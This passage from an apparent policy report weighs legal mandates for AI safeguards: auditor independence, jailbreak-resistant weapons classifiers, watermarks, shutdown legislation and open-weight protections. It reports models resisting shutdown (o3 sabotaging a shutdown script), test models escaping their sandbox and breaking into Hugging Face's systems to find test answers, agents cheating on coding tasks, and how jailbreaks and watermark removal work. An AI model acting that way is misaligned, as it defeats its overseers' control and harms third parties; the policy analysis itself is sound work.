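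Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. This is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects the result, though the experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the strength of a safeguard, which depends on who attacks it.

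Government testers could do the repeat measurements for AI. Teams like Britain's AI Security Institute are too small to audit every company, but they could attack a random sample of audited models and compare their results with the auditors'. Auditors would have more reason to do the work properly if they knew a skilled team might repeat it. A law would have to guarantee the testers access to the models.

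### Signs that an audit law is failing

An auditor may examine a company's documents without testing its safeguards. The Illinois law makes this more likely because the auditor's task is to judge whether the company met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. If the framework commits the company to monthly review meetings, the auditor can confirm that they took place and sign the report even if nobody tried to jailbreak the model. Because every report must describe its methods, the problem is easy to spot. A report that lists only interviews and documents is a warning sign, as is a clean audit of a company whose model outsiders can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars.

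There may also be too few auditors. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small at first, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, add that the law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board, so it describes "a profession that does not exist". They run a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from such a profession, but they are right about the gap in the law. California has begun to fill a similar gap. In September 2026, Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent auditors and another that creates a state registry with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts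 new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Signs of a shortage in Illinois would be the same few auditors on every company's report, or late reports.

A shortage of clients may be harder to fix than a shortage of auditors. There are only about five frontier developers, so a specialist auditing firm could depend on one or two of them for most of its income. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Illinois bans shared ownership and fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks its auditor and can choose another the next year. There is reason for suspicion when a company changes auditors after a critical report, or when an auditor has never written a critical report.

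Newsom's panel recommended that the state license auditors, withdraw licences from those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider choosing each company's auditor itself. The Gujarat results most directly support having the state choose. Auditors chosen this way could still have ties to the companies, because the people who understand these models move between the companies, the government and the research groups. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one author is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Limits on how soon auditors can take jobs at companies they have audited would help.

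Penalties may be too small to change what a company does. A $1 million fine is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois counts as large, and less than half an hour for one that earns $20 billion a year. A company that would save $10 million a year by dropping a safeguard it had promised would still save money after paying the maximum fine for a repeat violation, unless the attorney general could charge several violations at once. Bad publicity may deter it more than the fine, but only if the published copy of the audit still contains the finding. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. If companies in a state pay their fines and then repeat the violations, the state should replace the fixed fine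 with a share of revenue.

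## The conditions applied to four safeguards

Misuse classifiers come close to meeting all seven conditions for a mandate. Marks on generated content meet them fairly well for pictures but poorly for text. Companies can already switch off the models they sell, so a law that only required this ability would change little. Nobody has yet built a safeguard that reliably stays on an open-weight model after release.

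### Classifiers against help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. Its first classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, although participants in a public challenge found one universal jailbreak. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the second design over more than 1,700 hours, and Anthropic reports that they found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

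These results depend partly on a strict definition of a successful attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no jailbreak got answers to all eight test questions at half the detail an unprotected model would give. An attack that worked on seven of the eight would not count, although it would exceed FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Officials should assume that a skilled team with enough time will still get past the safeguard.

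Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Anthropic found that certain jailbreaks cut accuracy on a test of doctoral-level science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. The loss varied a lot, though, and the company thinks attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

The false refusal rate depends mostly on how wide a range of requests a company chooses to block. The second design's rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic blocks a much wider range for the more capable Fable 5, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports only that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts requests and the other counts sessions, and Fable 5's safeguards also cover hacking. Still, a legislature given the 0.05% figure should ask what range of requests the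 company had chosen to block.

The August 2026 rewrite of Fable 5's rules helped patients, students and doctors much more than scientists. The model still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable one, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Harmless and harmful work can look the same in this field. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom.

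Vetted scientists can get the same model with looser safeguards. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had enrolled the first life scientists in partnership with the US government by September 2026, but only American organisations had access. A vaccine laboratory in Denmark therefore had to use a less capable model, however careful the laboratory was.

Adoption is uneven. OpenAI runs classifiers for both biology and hacking on the models it sells. xAI wrote in its 2025 model card for Grok 4 that it filtered requests about biological and chemical weapons. A year later, Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models that FAR.AI tested. If xAI kept its filter, its case shows that a company can have a classifier and still offer very little protection. A law that required resistance to published jailbreaks would lead to changes at xAI, whereas one that only required a classifier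 might not.

Most of the other conditions are easier to judge. An epidemic would mostly harm people who had never used the model, and victims would struggle to trace it back to a chatbot. Regulators can check compliance by attacking the model. A classifier adds about 1% to computing costs, so a company that spends $2 billion a year running its models (an invented figure) would pay about $20 million. A mandate would add this cost only for companies that don't already run a classifier. Testing is a heavier burden for small companies, which is a reason for the government to do it.

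On this evidence, governments should require protection now, but in a narrow form. Anyone who serves a highly capable model to the public, whether or not they trained it, would have to show that published jailbreaks don't get it to help with a biological or chemical weapon. They would also have to publish false refusal rates for the professions most affected. Developers should continue to decide how their models handle legitimate but sensitive biology until scientists in every country covered by the rule can get vetted access within a reasonable time.

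The best argument against even a narrow mandate is that it would burden scientists while attackers switched to an open-weight model. Defenders faced a similar problem in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, needed to analyse an intrusion into its own systems. According to Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle*, closed Western models could not distinguish a legitimate investigator from an attacker and were no help, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

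That case involved hacking, where defenders and attackers ask nearly identical questions. Few scientists need step-by-step help to make a weapon, so a duty limited to such help would hinder them much less than Fable 5's broad restriction does. The point about attackers is harder to answer. A mandate on hosted models protects people only while those models are clearly better at this work than models anyone can download. If open-weight models catch up, the benefit shrinks towards zero but the burden stays the same, so the duty should expire unless the regulator finds that the gap still exists.

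### Marks on pictures, sound and video

The argument for marking generated content concerns a different kind of harm. Fake pictures and cloned voices are common, and most do limited damage individually.

The two main kinds of machine-readable mark that AI companies use are watermarks and signed metadata. Signed metadata is a record of origin with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice on marking promise to combine the two, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

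Signed metadata and watermarks have different weaknesses. Anyone can read signed metadata with free software, but *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) points out that social media platforms often strip it from pictures when people share them. A watermark stays in the pixels, and good ones survive ordinary resizing and compression, but reading one requires the right detector. Researchers have also shown since 2023 that running a picture through a second image generator can remove many watermarks while leaving the picture looking almost the same. Marks therefore work reasonably well on pictures that people share casually, but poorly on pictures from someone determined to deceive.

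Before the EU made marking compulsory, most companies didn't do it well. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and judged that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking. Only 8% adequately labelled deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of existing people, places or events. The large companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges scored much better on marking, so the adoption gap was mainly among smaller services. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the gap to conflicting incentives, since the public benefits from marks but providers often want to offer customers pictures with no sign that a machine made them. Competition is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

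Three governments have since made marking compulsory.

| Law | Start date | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers of generative AI systems, including open-source ones; people and companies that publish deepfakes | Providers put machine-readable marks on text, images, sound and video. Publishers of deepfakes disclose them. |
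| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, online platforms and app stores | Services add visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms check uploads for the metadata and tell users what they find. |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment; large platforms follow in January 2027 | Services with more than a million monthly users | They put hidden marks on images, sound and video, offer users a visible mark, and provide a free detection tool. |

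The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The EU originally gave no extra time for older systems. A 2026 amendment added a transitional period, which ended on 2 December, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

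The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it makes compliance easier, because signatories can rely on its measures while a company that uses another method has to convince each national authority separately that the method is adequate. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The part for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI or the image generator Midjourney, but the legal duty still covers them if they offer their systems in Europe.

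Text watermarking gives the clearest sign that the law changed behaviour. Google had marked text in its Gemini products since 2024 without a legal duty, but OpenAI built a text watermark and decided in 2024 not to release it. Anthropic began marking text from its new models only after August 2026, and explains that signing the EU code "required us to add a watermark". OpenAI has now signed the code too. For pictures, it is unclear whether the smaller services have followed, and the best test would be to repeat the 2025 survey of 50 generators.

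### Marks on text

A text watermark is carried by the model's choice of words, not by hidden characters. A language model often has several words that would fit equally well, and the watermark uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely. Google's version, SynthID-Text, draws several candidate words at each step, gives each a score that depends on the key and the preceding words, and runs them through a knock-out tournament that high-scoring words tend to win. Anyone with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether the average is suspiciously high.

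Suppose a model chooses between two equally good words 200 times in a passage, and the watermark's key favours one word in each pair. Ordinary text would contain about 100 favoured words. If the watermark makes the model pick the favoured word 60% of the time (an invented figure), the passage will contain about 120, a count that ordinary text would reach by chance only about 0.3% of the time. In a short answer with 20 such choices, the watermarked text would contain about 12 favoured words, and ordinary text would reach that count about 25% of the time. Editing also makes the watermark harder to detect. If somebody rewrites half of the long passage, the count falls to about 110, which ordinary text would reach about 9% of the time.

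This explains the strengths and limits that *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes. Text watermarks survive light editing, but a complete rewrite removes them. The researchers ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark changed quality no more than rerunning the model with a different random starting point did. On code, it reduced correctness by three percentage points with one model and by too little to measure with the other. Detecting the watermark in code was close to chance, because code leaves a model few free choices.

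Their main complaint is that outsiders can't check any of this on the models people actually use. Anthropic has promised that its watermark doesn't affect quality and carries no information about the user. Critics claimed that it ruins code and enables surveillance. Within a week, a tool that was supposed to remove it received more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The surveillance claim is the hardest to settle. SynthID-Text as published puts no information about users in the text, but a company that gave each customer a different key could find out who had generated a passage by trying the keys in turn. Outsiders couldn't tell which of these arrangements a company was using.

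False accusations are another problem. If a university checked 100,000 essays that students had written themselves, a detector that was wrong 0.1% of the time would wrongly flag about 100 of them. (These figures are invented, because no company has published its detector's error rate.) A student who asked a chatbot to tidy up their own essay could also be flagged, since the watermark shows only that a model was involved, not who did the thinking. In 2024, OpenAI cited such concerns, including the effect on people writing in a second language, as reasons for not releasing its watermark.

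Nemecek and colleagues propose remedies that a regulator could order now. Companies could release matched samples of marked and unmarked text and disclose how they set up the watermark. Accredited auditors could inspect how companies assign the keys. Regulators could set a shared testing method, and companies could make their detectors work on each other's marks. Anthropic's detection tool is so far open mainly to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, so most readers can't use it.

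Governments should therefore require marking now for AI-generated pictures, sound and video, together with a free public detector. The cost is small, the 2025 survey found a large gap, and inspectors can check compliance by generating a picture and examining the file. The strongest objection is that once most AI pictures carry a mark, people may trust an unmarked fake more, which can make deception easier. This is a danger if officials present the absence of a mark as proof that a picture is genuine, so they should present a mark only as evidence that a picture came from AI.

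Marking AI-generated text should become normal practice, but no new law should require it until independent testers have measured how often the companies' detectors wrongly flag human writing. Europe already requires marking and should use that requirement to obtain the missing evidence. Until the error rates are public, no school or employer should treat a positive result as proof of misconduct.

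### The ability to shut a model down

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it from producing answers, cut off one user or all of them, remove an ability such as web access, slow the model down, or switch customers to an earlier version. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that cutting off all users works in practice. According to Tom's Hardware, the company suspended everyone's access to its two most advanced models until July because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company couldn't check nationalities in real time.

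A shutdown control has no effect on weights that somebody has downloaded or stolen. It also can't undo what an AI agent has already done, such as copying files, passing on passwords or leaving a program running on another company's server. Stopping a model may cause harm if a hospital or power company depends on it. The control helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it.

The main American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would cover an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off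 its users and suspend individual accounts, and would have to report a serious incident within 15 days.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or a milder measure, after a "covered incident". A covered incident is sabotage of a lawful shutdown, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Some testing supports the concern about sabotage. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been told to allow the shutdown.

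A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The maximum fine is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company the bill covers has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, less than the $2 million fine. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is about nine hours of revenue.

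The drafting has some odd features. The secretary must issue binding rules within 90 days of enactment but has 180 days to publish the voluntary technical standards that would help companies follow them. The secretary can issue emergency orders only after an incident has occurred, so could not use one against a model that was about to cause a disaster unless it had already done something else on the list. The definition of loss of control is very wide, covering any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. That arguably includes an AI agent cheating on a programming task, which some leading models did in more than half of runs in Gray Swan's tests. Companies might have to report thousands of trivial cases, and officials could miss a serious one among them.

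### Why the Hugging Face breach might fall outside the bill

Lieu and Moran cited a security breach that had become public that month. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards turned off to measure the full extent of that ability. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

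The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. The bill also covers systems that a company offers to others, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), it never intended to release. An identical breach might therefore trigger neither the reporting duty nor the emergency power.

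The government could argue that the red-teaming exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and an environment is not controlled if the models have left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could claim that exclusion instead. The bill might still cover the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, was also involved in the breach. A court would have to decide, probably long after the emergency was over.

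The breach gave the bill publicity but couldn't have shaped its wording, which explains the mismatch. The posted text of the bill has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach.

A shutdown power would also have done nothing until somebody at OpenAI noticed the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. A team there had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what it meant. The models regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but it had no warning that it should until its own alert on 19 July, eleven days after the models regained access. It began stopping the tests the same day.

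Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that Congress could pass an imperfect law now and amend it later. Lieu, elected in November to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. As of 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by the January deadline, a member will have to reintroduce it, which would be a good time to fix the definitions.

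The most serious objection is that the government might misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were "far more likely" to use it wrongly than to stop an emergency with it. This objection is strengthened by the fact that the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without a published standard. The bill would at least require a report to Congress and allow an appeal, which is more protection than Anthropic had in June. Thierer also expects companies to settle for the legal minimum, which would create a "false baseline of safety", but that complaint applies to almost any minimum standard, and liability partly addresses it.

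A duty to be able to switch off public models fails the adoption condition, since the large companies can already do so. The gap is inside the companies, where agents work for days with little supervision. A useful rule would require companies to monitor their internal models and tests and to be able to stop them. But methods for containing and monitoring large groups of agents are still new, and no regulator has a test for them. For now, governments should therefore make internal monitoring and shutdown normal practice, through the standards that the accord's signatories have promised and through public reports on incidents.

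The shutdown duty should become law once a government tester can run a shutdown drill. The tester would pick one of a company's internal agents without warning. The company would have to stop it, cancel every password and permission it held, and prove that nothing it had started was still running. Several months of trial drills with willing companies would show what time limit is realistic. Legislators who distrust the government's power to order a shutdown could still vote for the drill if the duty were kept separate from that power.

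### Safeguards for open-weight models

A person who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, the watermark or the shutdown control, leaving only whatever protection the developer built into the weights.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives weak protection, because other people can reverse it with a little further training and share the result. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj counted 8,608 online collections of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their protections. He tested a sample on requests for things like election disinformation and criminal instructions. On average, the original models complied with 19.2% of these requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. The count shows that removing protections is easy and popular, but it is a poor measure of danger, because most people who download such models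 probably want fewer lectures and don't plan to hurt anyone.

Filtering the training data is more promising, because a model can't easily be made to recall what it never learned. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of further training on text about biological threats, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and results for models trained on DNA and protein sequences have been less encouraging.

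Other researchers have tried to train models to resist later alteration. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined several of these methods and found that small changes in how a tester retrained the model could make a method that had seemed to work fail. A regulator who approved such a method after one test would take a large risk, since nobody can recall released weights if the test was wrong.

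Opponents argue that a mandate would in effect ban open release. If the law requires safeguards that users can't remove, and no developer knows how to make them, the only way to comply is to keep the weights private. The ban would hurt universities, small companies and defenders such as Hugging Face, while the largest companies, which sell access to closed models, would lose some competitors. It would also apply only to developers the law can reach, so users could switch to foreign models like the one Hugging Face used.

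This argument has already changed legislation. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would initially have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully. After open-source developers protested, its drafters limited the duty to copies the developer still controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act does not settle this question. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service "or other similar mechanism", which might exclude a company that only publishes weights. A company that does both would seemingly have to be able to shut down copies it can't reach, unless the secretary's rules provided otherwise.

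One answer is that a mandate need not cover most open-weight models. A law could apply only to models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons despite the developer's protections, and few models would qualify at any given time. A developer could also publish a version with the dangerous knowledge filtered out and keep the unfiltered version on its own servers. On this view, the law would ban open release only when it would be dangerous, much as safety law keeps other unsafe products off the market.

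This answer is sound in principle, but it depends on reliably telling which models would be dangerous once altered. Testers would have to retrain the model as an attacker would, and work by Qi and colleagues suggests that the testers' verdict might depend on details of the method. The answer also does not address foreign models. A developer in another country could publish an equivalent model a few months later, and people intending misuse would download that one instead.

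Governments should therefore promote safeguards for open-weight models but not yet require them by law. They could fund tests of data filtering on much larger models, free filtered datasets, and better retraining tests. Meanwhile, the classifier duty should apply to any company that hosts a highly capable open-weight model for others, which would cover the many people who use such models without running them. Free classifiers already make this affordable for small hosts.

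The strongest objection to waiting is that if a developer publishes weights that help people build weapons, no later law can get them back. This is a good argument for requiring a check before release, even without requiring a safeguard. Suppose a three-month delay for testing costs $50 million in lost use, and there is a 1% chance that testing reveals a danger that would have caused $10 billion in damage. The expected saving is $100 million, twice the cost. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that no equivalent foreign model appears in the meantime. Only the few most capable models would need such a check, and the tester should retrain the model before judging it.

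A mandate for the safeguard itself would make sense once several independent teams had shown that the same method withstands determined attempts to remove it by retraining, on models as capable as those the law would cover. Developers could then comply and still publish their weights, so the argument that a mandate amounts to a ban on publishing weights would be much weaker.

### The four verdicts

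The judgments in this table are this report's own, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed them.

| Safeguard | Verdict | What to require, or the condition to meet first | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers against biological and chemical weapons help | Require now, in a narrow form | Anyone who serves a highly capable model must show that published jailbreaks don't get weapons help from it, and must publish false refusal rates. The duty expires if open-weight models catch up. | Scientists bear the cost, while attackers can switch to a model they run themselves |
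| Marks on generated content | Require now for pictures, sound and video; normalise for text | Marks on pictures, sound and video must come with a free public detector. For text, independent testers must first measure how often detectors flag human writing. | Determined deceivers remove the marks, and outsiders can't verify the companies' text watermarks |
| Shutdown controls | Normalise now, and require once a stated condition is met | A government tester must be able to run a timed drill on a company's internal agents as well as its public models | Officials could misuse a power to order shutdowns, so the law should treat that power separately |
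| Safeguards for open-weight models | Promote, with a compulsory test before release for the few most capable models | Several independent teams must show that one method survives determined retraining on models of that ability | Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting may be a mistake that no later law can fix |
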